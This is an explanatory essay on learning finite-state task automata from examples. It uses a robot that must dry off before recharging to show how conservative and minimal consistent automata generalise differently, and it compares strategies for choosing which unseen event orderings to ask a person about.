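# Asking people about event orderings on which learned task automata disagree

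## What is a task automaton, and why do several fit the same examples?

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the sequence of events an agent has produced and classifies the agent's performance of the task as acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward) use these machines for tasks in which order matters, such as when a robot has to dry itself before it plugs into a charger. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that writing the machine by hand is laborious and prone to errors that lead to unintended behaviour, so much research has the agent learn it from examples instead. But many machines fit any finite set of examples, and they classify some orderings of events that the agent hasn't been shown differently. If the agent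 can find those orderings, it can ask a person about them before it acts.

### From experience to traces

The automaton receives only named events, which a labelling function extracts from the agent's raw experience of positions, actions and sensor readings. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write this function as L: S × A × S → 2^P, where S is the set of environment states, A the set of actions and P the set of events the agent can detect. For each step, the function takes a state, an action and the state that followed, and returns the subset of P that occurred, which may be empty. In their office grid world, the events include picking up coffee, picking up the mail, reaching the office and stepping on a decoration, which breaks it.

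A trace, or ordering, is a finite sequence of events. If at most one event happens per step, and steps without an event are omitted, then a word can represent a trace, with one letter for each event. Let *w* mean that the robot gets wet, *d* that it dries off and *r* that it recharges. A robot that steps into water, then reaches a drying mat and then a charger produces *wdr*, however many blank tiles it crosses along the way.

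The choice of events limits which runs any automaton can tell apart. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the task has ended. If the robot could not detect that it had dried off, it would record *wr* both when it dried itself before going to the charger and when it went there dripping wet. No automaton could treat those two runs differently, and asking more questions about traces would not help. Most work on learning these machines takes a labelling function as given. Shehab and colleagues present theirs as the first framework to learn the function and the machine together.

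### The machine

The usual formal object is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has five parts, (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is the alphabet, here the set of events.
- δ: Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and event.
- q₀ is the start state.
- F ⊆ Q is the set of accepting states.

The automaton starts in q₀ and makes one transition for each event in a trace. We extend δ from single events to whole traces by setting δ(q, ε) = q and δ(q, xa) = δ(δ(q, x), a), where ε is the empty trace, x is any trace, and a is the event that follows it. The automaton accepts x if δ(q₀, x) is in F and rejects it otherwise.

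The current state is the automaton's entire memory. If two traces lead to the same state, the automaton treats them alike whatever happens next. Because this memory is finite, no DFA can enforce a rule such as "dry off exactly as many times as you got wet", where the count has no upper limit.

A reward machine has the same structure but gives rewards on its transitions instead of a single verdict. (In the general definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each state outputs a reward function; in a simple reward machine, each transition carries a number.) In their coffee task, the machine stays in its start state until the agent picks up coffee, then gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the office therefore earns 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent picked up coffee first, which a reward based on the current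 step alone could not express. For a task that ends once it is completed, you can turn a verdict into a reward by putting 1 on the transition that completes the task and 0 on every other transition.

### A robot that should dry off first

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, introduced a small grid world that later papers have reused several times. The robot has to reach a recharge tile without touching lava, and if it steps into water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A cut-down version drops the lava and keeps the events *w*, *d* and *r*. The agent has these labels from a person:

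- acceptable: *r* and *wdr*
- unacceptable: ε, *w* and *wd*

The rule the person has in mind, which the agent does not know, is that the task is done once the robot recharges while dry, and that it then stays done. As a DFA it needs three states:

| State | after *w* | after *d* | after *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | wet | dry | done |
| wet | wet | dry | wet |
| done (accepting) | done | done | done |

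On *wdr* this automaton goes from dry to wet, back to dry and then to done, so it accepts. On *wr* it goes to wet and stays there, so it rejects. The rule is less strict than the one in the 2017 grid world, which also tracks whether the robot ever recharged while wet and fails the run if it did. Here a wet recharge has no effect, so a robot that then dries itself and recharges again, producing *wrdr*, has done the task.

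A person would supply these five labels by watching two runs and saying, at each point, whether the task is done yet. Neither run contains a wet recharge, so *wr* has no label. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) lists labelled examples for the same task, including *r*, *wdr*, *w* and *wd* with the labels above, and *wr* as a negative example. The label for *wr* is deliberately omitted here to leave a real gap in what the agent knows about the task.

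### Samples, version spaces and queries

The sample consists of the traces labelled so far, divided into two disjoint finite sets, the acceptable traces and the unacceptable ones. A machine is consistent with the sample if it accepts every trace in the first set and rejects every trace in the second. The version space is the set of all consistent machines within some chosen class. The term goes back to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which applied the idea to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Each new training instance eliminates the rules that conflict with it, and the remaining rules form the version space. Similarly, if the person told the robot that *wr* is unacceptable, every automaton that accepts *wr* would be removed from the version space.

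The standard terms for the questions a learner can ask come from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). In a membership query, the learner asks the teacher about a single item. For the robot, the question is "is this trace acceptable?" In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole machine and asks whether it is right. The teacher either says yes or gives a counterexample, which is a trace on which the machine gives the wrong verdict. In Angluin's poker example, the learner makes a membership query by asking whether one hand beats another, and an equivalence query by offering a general description of the winning hands. The teacher then confirms the description or gives a pair of hands that it gets wrong.

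Most people could say whether a robot may recharge straight after getting wet, but few would want to check a transition table. Angluin warned that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2023) describes such queries as often impractical.

A demonstration is an unlabelled path produced by somebody trying to do the task. The path may not satisfy the task, because the demonstrator may slip or the agent may have seen only the beginning. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the grid world in which wind pushes the demonstrator downwards with probability 1/32, whatever move it attempts. In the demonstration, it slips into the water and then takes a detour to the drying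 tile. An observer can infer a good deal from that detour, but nobody has labelled the shorter path that skips the tile.

### Why the examples do not settle the rule

A second automaton has two states, "not done" and "done". It starts in "not done", *r* moves it to "done", *w* and *d* change nothing, and it never leaves "done". It accepts *r* and *wdr* and rejects ε, *w* and *wd*, so it fits the sample as well as the intended automaton. It also accepts *wr*.

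Learning algorithms do produce machines of this kind. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026), a learner set to merge states aggressively turned five demonstrations from the grid world into an automaton that required only that the robot reach a charging station.

Given any consistent automaton and any trace x outside the sample, we can build another consistent automaton that differs from the first only on x. The construction uses a second automaton that accepts only x, made of a chain with one transition per event of x, plus one dead state for all traces that leave the chain. Running the two side by side and accepting when exactly one of them accepts gives a new DFA. It agrees with the original on every trace except x, and it is still consistent because x has no label. The sample is finite and there are infinitely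 many traces outside it (*wdwd*, *wdwdwd* and so on), so this construction yields infinitely many consistent automata, each accepting a different set of traces.

Even among the 40 traces of at most three events over *w*, *d* and *r*, the person has labelled only five. The other 35 allow 2³⁵ patterns of verdicts, about 34 billion, and every pattern has an automaton that matches it.

Most of those automata are absurd as guesses about what anybody wants. Preferring small ones requires an assumption about what people's rules tend to look like, and the examples provide no evidence for it. The assumption fails for the robot, because the intended rule needs three states and two are enough to fit the sample. Limiting the number of states does make the version space finite. With three events and two states, there are six transitions with two possible targets each, and each state either accepts or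 does not, which gives 2⁶ × 2² = 256 automata, of which eight fit the sample. With three states, the total is already 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464, counting separately those that differ only in the names of their states.

This preference is also hard to act on computationally. Gold proved in 1978 that finding a smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and no such method is known. His proof concerned a kind of Mealy machine, which puts its outputs on transitions. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found errors in two published adaptations of the proof to DFAs over two symbols and supplied a correct one. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, showed that the problem stays NP-hard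 when the sample consists of all the prefixes of one string, which is what a person supplies by watching a single run of a task and judging it after each step.

These worst-case results are less of a problem for tasks as small as the robot's. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, translate the search into a Boolean formula and pass it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true and false values for the variables that make the formula true. They give methods for finding one smallest consistent automaton and for listing them all.

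Some disagreements between consistent machines don't need to be resolved. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several reward machines can encode the same reward function. These machines agree on every sequence of labels the environment can produce, but may differ on sequences it cannot. If every path from the water to a charger crossed a drying tile, *wr* would never occur, and the robot would not need to resolve a disagreement about it.

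This robot, however, could take a short route to the charger that goes through the water without passing a drying tile, which would produce the trace *wr*. The two-state automaton accepts that trace and the three-state automaton rejects it. Both fit everything the person has told the robot, which doesn't include a label for *wr*.

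## How do a conservative and a minimal machine treat an ordering nobody has shown?

A conservative machine rejects *wr*, recharging straight after getting wet, because no example supports it. A minimal machine, which has as few states as possible while staying consistent with the examples, accepts it. There are only five labelled traces, so we can build both machines by hand and see why they differ.

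### The conservative machine

The construction starts with one state for each prefix of a labelled trace. The five prefixes are ε, *w*, *wd*, *wdr* and *r*. Their states form a prefix tree, linked by the events that extend one prefix into the next. The states for *r* and *wdr* accept, and the other three reject.

The tree has four transitions because only four different steps occur in the examples. A complete automaton needs a transition for every pair of state and event, or fifteen for these five states and three events. The conservative machine sends the eleven missing transitions to a sixth state, a rejecting sink that no event leaves, so it rejects any trace that departs from the examples.

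Two of the six states now do the same job. After *r* and after *wdr* the machine accepts, and any further event leads to the sink, so we can merge them without changing a verdict. No other pair can merge in this way. From the start, *r* and *wdr* lead to acceptance, from "wet" only *dr* does, from "wet, then dried" only *r* does, and from the sink nothing does. That leaves five states:

| State | after *w* | after *d* | after *r* |
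|---|---|---|---|
| start | wet | sink | done |
| wet | sink | wet, then dried | sink |
| wet, then dried | sink | sink | done |
| done (accepting) | sink | sink | sink |
| sink | sink | sink | sink |

This machine accepts only *r* and *wdr*. It rejects *wr*, as the person would. But it also rejects *dr*, where a dry robot crosses a drying mat on its way to the charger, and *rw*, where the robot gets wet after finishing the task.

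The sink is stricter than the labels that led to it. When the person labelled *w* unacceptable, they meant that the task wasn't done yet, but a robot in the sink can never complete the task. A robot that steps into water twice enters the sink on the second step and can't leave it by drying off and recharging, although the person would be satisfied with *wwdr*.

Of the 40 traces with at most three events, the person's rule accepts 19. The conservative machine accepts two of those 19 and none of the other 21. More labels would slowly increase the number of those 19 that it accepts. But a finite sample gives a finite tree, so however many traces the person labels, the machine accepts only finitely many of the infinitely many that the rule accepts.

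### The minimal machines

One state cannot fit the sample, because the person rejected ε and accepted *r*. With two states, the labels determine half of the transitions:

- ε is unacceptable, so the start state rejects.
- *r* is acceptable, so *r* leads from the start to the second state, which accepts.
- *w* is unacceptable, so *w* leaves the machine in the start state.
- *wd* is unacceptable, and the machine is still in the start state after *w*, so *d* leaves it there too.

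The remaining label, for *wdr*, adds nothing, because these transitions already lead that trace to the accepting state.

The sample does not determine the three transitions out of the accepting state, because nothing follows the recharge in either run the person watched. Each transition can stay in the accepting state or return to the start, so exactly eight (2³) of the 256 two-state automata fit the sample. These eight minimal machines represent different rules, and their verdicts on *rw*, *rd* and *rr* distinguish them.

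The machines agree on *wr*. The machine is still in its start state after *w*, and *r* leads from there to acceptance. All eight machines accept every trace in which the robot recharges only once, at the end.

| Trace | Person's rule | Conservative machine | The eight minimal machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wr* | reject | reject | all accept |
| *dr* | accept | reject | all accept |
| *wdwdr* | accept | reject | all accept |
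| *rw* | accept | reject | four accept, four reject |
| *d* | reject | reject | all reject |

The minimal machines accept the unseen orderings *dr*, *wdwdr* and *wr* because they have too few states to reject them. This permissive generalisation is right for *dr* and *wdwdr* but wrong for *wr*.

### The merge that causes the trouble

In the prefix tree, the states "start", "wet" and "wet, then dried" all reject, and a two-state machine merges them into one. Merging "start" with "wet, then dried" is correct, because a robot that has dried off is in the same position as one that never got wet. Merging "wet" with them saves another state but is a mistake. Recharging leads from the start to acceptance, so after the merge it also leads from "wet" to acceptance. The machine then can't distinguish a wet robot from a dry one, which is the distinction the person cares about.

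Nothing in the sample forbids merging "start" and "wet". Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, call two states apart if some sequence of events leads from one to an accepting state and from the other to a rejecting state. States that are apart can never be merged. "Start" and "wet" are not apart, because the only sequence labelled from both is the empty one, and both reject it. If the person rejected *wr*, the event *r* would show that they are apart, and two states would no longer be enough. The correct merge, of "start" with "wet, then dried", has slightly better evidence, since *r* leads to acceptance from both. But a learner that only minimises the number of states ignores this.

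Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994), in *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, described learning finite automata in general as a search through such merges. They build a tree from the acceptable traces and arrange all the ways of grouping its states into a lattice, where one grouping comes before another if further merging turns the first into the second. The tree itself is at one end, and a single state that accepts everything is at the other. Dupont and Miclet (1998), in a longer account, *Inférence grammaticale régulière*, give the property that matters most here, which is that merging states can add accepted traces but never remove any. They also give the number of possible groupings, about 8.5 × 10²³ for a tree of 30 states.

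The five states in the robot's tree can be grouped in 52 ways. Ten of these groupings fit the labels, because the two accepting states may merge with each other but not with any of the other three. Six of the ten accept *wr*, and they are the ones that group "wet" with "start" or with "wet, then dried".

Dupont and Miclet call the most general groupings, those that cannot be merged further without accepting a trace labelled unacceptable, the border set. They look for the smallest consistent automaton in this set. Their automata may lack transitions, and reject any trace that needs a missing one. The robot's border set contains a single automaton, which has two states and lacks all three transitions out of the accepting state. The eight minimal machines are the eight ways of filling in those transitions.

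The person's own rule is not in this lattice. Dupont and colleagues can guarantee that the lattice contains the target automaton only if the acceptable traces use all of its transitions, and *r* and *wdr* use three of the nine. For example, no grouping that fits the labels accepts *rw*, because neither run continues after the recharge.

### Smallest is not most permissive

Along a chain of merges, machines with fewer states are always more permissive, but this does not hold between consistent machines in general.

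If we mark the conservative machine's sink "no evidence" instead of "reject", we get a three-valued automaton, whose states may accept, reject or be undecided. Chen, Farzan and colleagues define such machines in *Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification* and point out two ways to turn one into an ordinary automaton. Making every undecided state reject gives back the conservative machine, while making them all accept gives a machine that accepts everything except ε, *w* and *wd*. Every consistent automaton accepts everything the conservative machine accepts and rejects everything the second machine rejects.

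These are the two ends of what Mitchell calls a version space. It runs from the most specific hypotheses (his term for candidate rules), which accept as little as the examples allow, to the most general, which accept as much as the examples allow. If the number of states is unlimited, there is only one rule at each end.

The most general machine has four states after merging, and a minimal one has two. The most general machine accepts *d*, so under it a robot that only rolled over a drying mat would have completed the task. All eight minimal machines reject *d*, even though they are smaller.

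The eight machines also vary a good deal. The most permissive, which never leaves its accepting state, accepts 25 of the 40 short traces. If every event after the recharge instead leads back to the start, the machine accepts only ten. That machine accepts three traces that the person would reject (*wr*, *wwr* and *dwr*) and rejects twelve that the person would accept. An agent that uses a solver to find a smallest machine may get either of these, or one of the six in between, depending on how the solver fills in the free transitions.

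### Keeping "no evidence" as a verdict

The conservative machine rejects both *w* and *wr*, but the person has judged only *w*. The three-valued machine distinguishes them, which helps an agent identify orderings the person hasn't judged.

Such machines also take little computation to build. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) starts from a labelled sample and merges equivalent states, working backwards from the leaves of the tree. Two states are equivalent if they have the same verdict and every event leads from both to the same state. For the robot, this merges only the two accepting states. If the traces arrive in alphabetical order, the program can also build the merged machine without constructing the whole tree. The merged machine is much smaller than the tree when traces share endings. On one benchmark with five events and traces of length ten, the tree has 3,369,694 states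 and the merged machine has 747. A satisfiability solver then looks for the smallest ordinary automaton that fits the merged machine. On random samples, this was about three times as fast on average as the two earlier tools in the comparison.

The usual name for the third verdict in this literature is "don't care", which is misleading for the robot. Chen and colleagues wanted to verify large systems one component at a time, and for this they needed a small automaton between two known limits. Any automaton between the limits would serve, so the traces in the gap didn't matter. With the robot, the person may care very much about *wr* but hasn't been asked. A solver that minimizes the three-valued machine accepts or rejects undecided traces in whatever way saves states, whether they are undecided because nobody minds or because nobody has thought of them.

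On its own, though, the third verdict generalises no more than the conservative machine does. It comes up for 35 of the 40 short traces, and the machine provides no reason to single out *wr* from the other 34.

### The tightest rule within a state limit

A less drastic kind of caution is to limit the number of states and then choose the strictest machine that fits. Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, proposed this for learning from acceptable traces alone. With only such traces, neither size nor strictness is a useful criterion by itself, because the smallest machine that fits is a single state that accepts everything and the strictest accepts only the examples. Their method therefore considers the automata with at most n states that accept all the examples, and finds one such that no other accepts a strictly smaller set of traces.

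Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, reduced the number of search rounds to roughly a tenth of what the earlier method needed, with comparable running time. Their algorithm starts with the machine that accepts everything and repeatedly uses a satisfiability solver to find one that accepts strictly less, until none exists. They note that the same limit can have several tightest machines, since two sets of traces may overlap without either containing the other.

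Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, compare counts instead of sets. They count the traces of length at most 2n − 2 that each machine accepts, and choose a machine with the lowest count. No other candidate can accept strictly less than the chosen machine, because it would then have a lower count. This follows from the length limit, since two automata with at most n states each that accept different sets of traces must differ on some trace of that length or shorter. Deciding whether a given count is achievable is NP-complete. Their implementation was slower than Roy and colleagues' algorithm, but they found that a quick approximate version of the count gave that algorithm a promising starting point.

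The robot isn't among their examples, but it is small enough to work out by cases. Given only *r* and *wdr* as acceptable traces, the lowest counts belong to these machines:

| States allowed | What the machine accepts |
|---|---|
| 3 | one or more events, each *w* or *r*, with a single *d* between each and the next |
| 4 | *r* after any number of repetitions of *wd* |
| 5 or more | only *r* and *wdr* |

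The four-state machine is the best of these. It makes the correct merge and not the wrong one, so it accepts *wdwdr*, which nobody has shown, and still rejects *wr*. But it appears only if somebody sets the state limit to four. The five-state machine does not generalise at all. The three-state machine, which is the size of the person's actual rule, accepts *w*, a trace the person has labelled unacceptable. Adding the unacceptable traces as constraints would exclude that machine, but would not determine which limit the agent should choose.

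### What can be said for each default

If we only count correct verdicts, the most permissive minimal machine does best, agreeing with the person on 34 of the 40 short traces, while the conservative machine agrees on 23. People's rules often ignore most of what happens, and a robot that needed separate approval for *dr*, *ddr* and *dddr* would frustrate people.

In all six errors, however, the robot recharges only while wet, which is the one thing the person's rule is meant to exclude. An agent that acts on the permissive machine could therefore be right nearly all the time and still recharge while wet. How to weigh this against the 17 acceptable traces that the conservative machine refuses depends on the loss assigned to each error.

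The errors also come to light in different ways. Dupont and Miclet point out that if a learned rule accepts everything the true rule accepts and more, no acceptable example can contradict it. The most permissive two-state machine has learned such a rule. The person could demonstrate a thousand good runs, with the robot drying itself in each, and the machine would accept them all. Only an example labelled unacceptable could expose the error, and such examples are hard to collect where mistakes are dangerous. Roy and colleagues cite medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting them could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. The robot's three unacceptable traces do not expose the error, because they are just unfinished versions of good runs.

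By contrast, the first demonstration of *dr* or *wdwdr* would show that the conservative machine is too strict. I think this is the best argument for caution as a default, but it assumes that somebody keeps demonstrating. An agent left to itself would avoid the orderings its machine rejects, so it would never find out they were fine. Refusing isn't always safe either, because a robot that counts a run as lost after crossing an extra drying mat may stop heading for the charger and run out of power.

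If the agent asked about *wr*, it would not need to rely on either default. But it would not find that question by comparing the minimal machines with one another, because all eight accept *wr*.

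## Which candidate machines should be compared?

Comparing machines only produces questions about event orderings on which they disagree, so the choice of candidates limits what the agent can ask. If the robot compares the smallest machines with one another, it never asks about *wr*, recharging straight after getting wet. If it compares a conservative machine with a minimal one, it always asks about *wr*, but it also asks many questions that a person would find pointless. The agent could also ask about each merge as it makes it, which takes few questions but misses *wr*, or it could keep every machine up to some number of states.

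### Two of the smallest machines

The usual procedure is a piece of folklore that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues print in the 2025 version of *L\*LM* under the name guess_dfa_VL (the VL stands for version space learning). It takes a sample and a budget of questions, and repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Find two consistent machines of minimal size.
2. Draw a trace that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
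3. Ask whether that trace is acceptable.
4. Add the answer to the sample.

It then returns one smallest consistent machine. In *L\*LM* a language model answers the questions, but a person could do so instead.

Step 2 can't fail if the two machines are different and both are as small as possible. A smallest consistent machine has no redundant states, and only one such machine accepts a given set of traces, apart from the names of its states. The solver only has to avoid returning the same machine twice with its states renamed. The PyPI library *dfa-identify*, which *L\*LM* uses, has a setting that guarantees this.

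Eight minimal machines fit the robot's five labels, and they differ only in where *w*, *d* and *r* lead after the first recharge. Asking about *rw*, *rd* and *rr* is enough to choose between them. The person accepts all three, because a finished task stays finished. This leaves one machine, which accepts any trace in which *r* has occurred, including *wr*, which the robot has never asked about.

The two machines in step 2 disagree about the trace, so whichever answer the person gives, one of them fits it. A question chosen this way can therefore never show that two states are too few. Every two-state machine that fits the original labels accepts *wr*, so the procedure returns a machine that accepts *wr* no matter which questions it asks, how many it asks, or how the person answers.

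This can even lead the robot to misread a helpful answer. Suppose that step 2 draws *wrw* instead of *rw*. The person says it is unacceptable because the robot recharged only while wet. A two-state machine can fit that answer only if getting wet after a recharge undoes the recharge. All the remaining candidates would then reject *rw*, which the person accepts, and still accept *wr*.

All eight machines accept *wr*, but their agreement would prove that *wr* is acceptable only if the person's rule needed no more than two states, and the rule needs three.

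### When only one smallest machine is left

After the answers to *rw*, *rd* and *rr*, step 1 requires two machines of minimal size, but only one exists. The pseudocode has no branch for this case, and its only stopping rule is the budget. If "minimal size" means the smallest size that fits, the procedure has no second machine to compare. If it means the two smallest machines available, the second will have three states.

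The library's documentation is unclear about whether the library compares only the smallest consistent machines. It describes find_dfas as returning all consistent machines of the smallest size, which would be one machine here. But PyPI also shows an example of the library's active learner, taken from its unit tests, that starts with no labels, asks 20 questions about strings of zeros and ones, and recovers the two-state machine for "the sum is even". A learner that compared only the smallest machines could not do this. It would start with the two one-state machines, one accepting everything and the other nothing, and its first question would rule out one of them, leaving it nothing to compare. So the library must do something else as well, such as moving on to larger machines or asking some questions at random.

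In their experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues split the question budget between random questions and questions that distinguish two candidates. A random question could be *wr*. In the exchange with the language model that they print, an analysis of the demonstrations had already supplied the label for *wr*, so they didn't need to ask the model about it.

If the search moves on to three states, the robot can ask about *wr*, though not necessarily soon. After the three answers, 166 different rules that need exactly three states fit the labels, and 18 of them reject *wr*. (These counts come from working through the possible transitions by hand.) If the solver returns one of the other 148, the robot will ask about something else, perhaps whether crossing a drying mat completes the task. But the person's own rule is among the 18, and no truthful answer can eliminate it, so a robot that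 keeps comparing the two-state machine with three-state ones will eventually have to ask about some wet recharge. However, larger machines may contain redundant states, so two of them can look different while accepting exactly the same traces, and the solver has to discard such pairs.

Laumen and colleagues handle the single survivor differently. Their learner raises its limit on the number of states if the answers show that there are more different states than the limit allows, or if a solver finds that no machine within the limit fits. If a machine fits, the learner shows it to the teacher, who either approves it or returns a trace on which it is wrong. The learner's ordinary questions can cover only traces that go a little beyond the states already known to be different. With a limit of two states, the robot could ask about *d*, *rw*, *rd* and *rr*, each of which is one event beyond the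 start or the recharge, but not about *wr*, which is two events from the start. It would learn about *wr* only if the teacher noticed the problem in the finished machine. If the limit were set to three in advance, the same rules would let the robot ask about *wr*.

### A conservative machine and a minimal one

The conservative machine rejects *wr* and all eight minimal machines accept it, so the robot can compare the conservative machine with whichever minimal machine its solver returns and find *wr* among the differences. It doesn't need to consider three-state machines.

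The trouble is how much else it finds. Of the 40 traces with at most three events, the most permissive minimal machine accepts the 25 that contain an *r*, and the conservative machine accepts only two of those, which leaves 23 disagreements. The person would say yes to 17 of them (*dr*, *rw*, *ddr* and so on) and no to the six in which the robot recharges only while wet:

- *wr*, *wwr* and *dwr*, where the run ends with the wet recharge
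- *wrw*, *wrd* and *wrr*, where it continues for one more event.

With traces of up to four events there are 88 disagreements, and with up to five there are 299.

One answer can greatly improve the minimal machines in the comparison. If the person rejects *wr*, there are 486 minimal machines, all with three states, and in every one a wet robot that dries off returns to the start state. The labels now force this merge, which is the correct one from the prefix tree. All 486 machines also accept *wdwdr*, a sequence nobody has shown the robot.

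Each answer changes the conservative machine very little. If the person accepts *dr*, the machine adds *dr* but still rejects *ddr*. Even if the solver returned the person's exact rule as its minimal machine, the conservative machine would still disagree with it on 17 short traces, and the person would have to accept each one. An agent that uses this pair can't ask about every disagreement, so it needs a way to choose among them.

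When the two machines agree, the robot can trust an acceptance but not always a rejection. If both accept a trace, the person has labelled it acceptable, because the conservative machine accepts nothing else. An agent that acts without asking only when both machines accept will never act on a guess. If both reject a trace, the rejection is certain to be correct only if the person's rule accepts nothing that the minimal machine rejects. This holds for the machine that accepts whenever *r* has occurred. It doesn't hold for the strictest of the eight, in which any event after the recharge leads back to the start. That machine and the conservative one disagree on only eight short traces, but they both reject 12 that the person would accept, including *rw*. The robot would refuse those 12 without asking, which wastes opportunities but doesn't lead to a wet recharge.

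### The precedent in neural networks

The closest published precedent for this pairing comes from neural networks. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, studied learners that choose which examples to have labelled. They defined the region of uncertainty for a class of concepts C and a set of labelled examples S as

R(S) = {x : c₁(x) ≠ c₂(x) for some c₁ and c₂ in C that are both consistent with S}.

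If the true concept is in C, a label outside this region adds nothing, because every consistent concept classifies the points there the same way. Their learner queries only points inside the region and recalculates the region as answers come in.

Nobody can list every concept a neural network could represent, so Cohn and colleagues trained just two networks, one to accept as little as the examples allowed and the other to accept as much as possible. To train the strict network, they drew extra unlabelled points and marked them all as negative, but gave them less weight than the real examples, so that the real examples took precedence in any conflict. They trained the permissive network the same way, but marked the extra points as positive. The learner then asked about points on which the two networks differed, so any answer ruled out one of them.

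In one test, the networks had to predict whether an electrical grid was secure, which normally takes a slow calculation. They started with 500 random examples. Adding 300 chosen in this way gave an error of 5.17%, against 5.47% for 800 random examples. Adding 2,000 instead gave an error of 4.21%, against 4.82% for 2,500 random examples. These gains are modest and came from a single round of choosing.

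A simpler method that they tried fails in much the same way as comparing the smallest automata. It used one network and asked about points where the output was neither clearly yes nor clearly no. The task was to recognise points inside either of two triangles. In one run, the initial sample contained no positive examples from the triangle on the right, and the network confidently classified that area as negative. Ten rounds of questions all went to the area around the other triangle, because the network was uncertain only about details of what it had already found. Similarly, the eight minimal machines differ only about what follows the first recharge.

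The robot's pair differs slightly from the one Cohn and colleagues used, because a minimal machine is not the most general one. Comparing the conservative machine with the most general one would put all 35 unlabelled short traces in dispute. Using the machine that accepts whenever *r* has occurred removes the 12 traces without any recharge, all of which the person would have said no to. The preference for small machines is therefore somewhat useful here, though it also led to the mistake about *wr*.

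Cohn and colleagues warned that the region of uncertainty can cover the whole domain until the concept is well learned. If the automata can have any number of states, the region always includes every unlabelled trace, because some automata that fit the labelled traces accept it and others reject it.

### Asking about each merge

An agent could avoid comparing finished machines altogether and ask about each generalisation as it makes it. Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, developed a method of this kind to help software analysts find out what a new system should do. QSM stands for query-driven state merging. The user supplies a few scenarios, which are sequences of events that the system should or should not allow, and the program works as follows:

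1. Build the prefix tree of the acceptable scenarios.
2. Choose a state q and an earlier state q′ and merge them, together with any other states that have to merge to keep the machine deterministic.
3. If the merged machine accepts a scenario labelled unacceptable, discard the merge.
4. Otherwise, ask the user about scenarios that the merged machine accepts and the current one doesn't.
5. If the user accepts them all, keep the merge. If the user rejects one, add it to the sample and start again.

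A merge can add infinitely many traces, so step 4 needs a rule for picking a few. The program takes the shortest trace that leads to q′ and attaches a continuation that leads from q to acceptance. If the current machine doesn't accept the resulting trace, the program asks about it. In the paper's train example, one question is whether the controller can restart the train after starting and stopping it.

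In the paper, every beginning of an acceptable scenario is also acceptable. This isn't true for the robot, but Dupont and colleagues note that the algorithm doesn't depend on it, so we can try the algorithm on the robot's prefix tree. The problematic merge has "wet" as q and the start as q′. The shortest trace to the start is ε, and the only continuation that leads from "wet" to acceptance is *dr*, so the robot asks about *dr*. The person says yes, since a dry robot may cross a drying mat, and the robot keeps the merge and accepts *wr* from then on.

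The next merge combines the state after "wet, then dried" with the start state. The only continuation is *r*, which the machine already accepts from the start, so the robot asks no question. In total, the robot has asked only one question, the wrong one, and it ends up with a two-state machine.

The rule fails here because it checks that everything that works for a wet robot also works for a dry one, which is true, but not the reverse. Getting wet takes away a permission and adds none, so the rule can't detect the difference. I expect many safety rules to have this form. In the train example, the rule that the doors must not open straight after the train starts didn't depend on the generator, because the user supplied it at the outset as an unacceptable scenario.

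To keep two states apart, a sample must contain a continuation that leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other, and it doesn't matter which is which. A generator that also attached continuations of q′ to the shortest trace for q would produce a question about *wr* in this case. It would produce more questions, but I think that would be worth it where a wrong merge could be dangerous.

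QSM does much better on the systems it was designed for. The evaluation used a program that knew the right answer to simulate the user, and counted the program's replies under two orders of merging states. The original order takes states by their position in the tree. The other, called blue-fringe, evaluates the possible merges first and starts with the one with the most support from existing labels.

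| System | Events | States | Questions, original order | Questions, blue-fringe | Blue-fringe with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 8 | 10 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Train | 13 | 17 | 87 | 10 | 5 |
| Phone | 16 | 23 | 177 | 23 | 10 |

Blue-fringe found the correct model in all three cases. The original order produced incorrect models of the mine pump and the phone system, even though it required far more questions. These results probably overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because Dupont and colleagues deliberately prepared scenarios rich enough for at least one of the settings to succeed. They say that a real user's scenarios are not guaranteed to be rich enough.

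They also tested QSM on random automata with two events. When the targets had 200 states and blue-fringe received 3% of the full training sample, it classified 95% of new traces correctly with questions and 67% without them.

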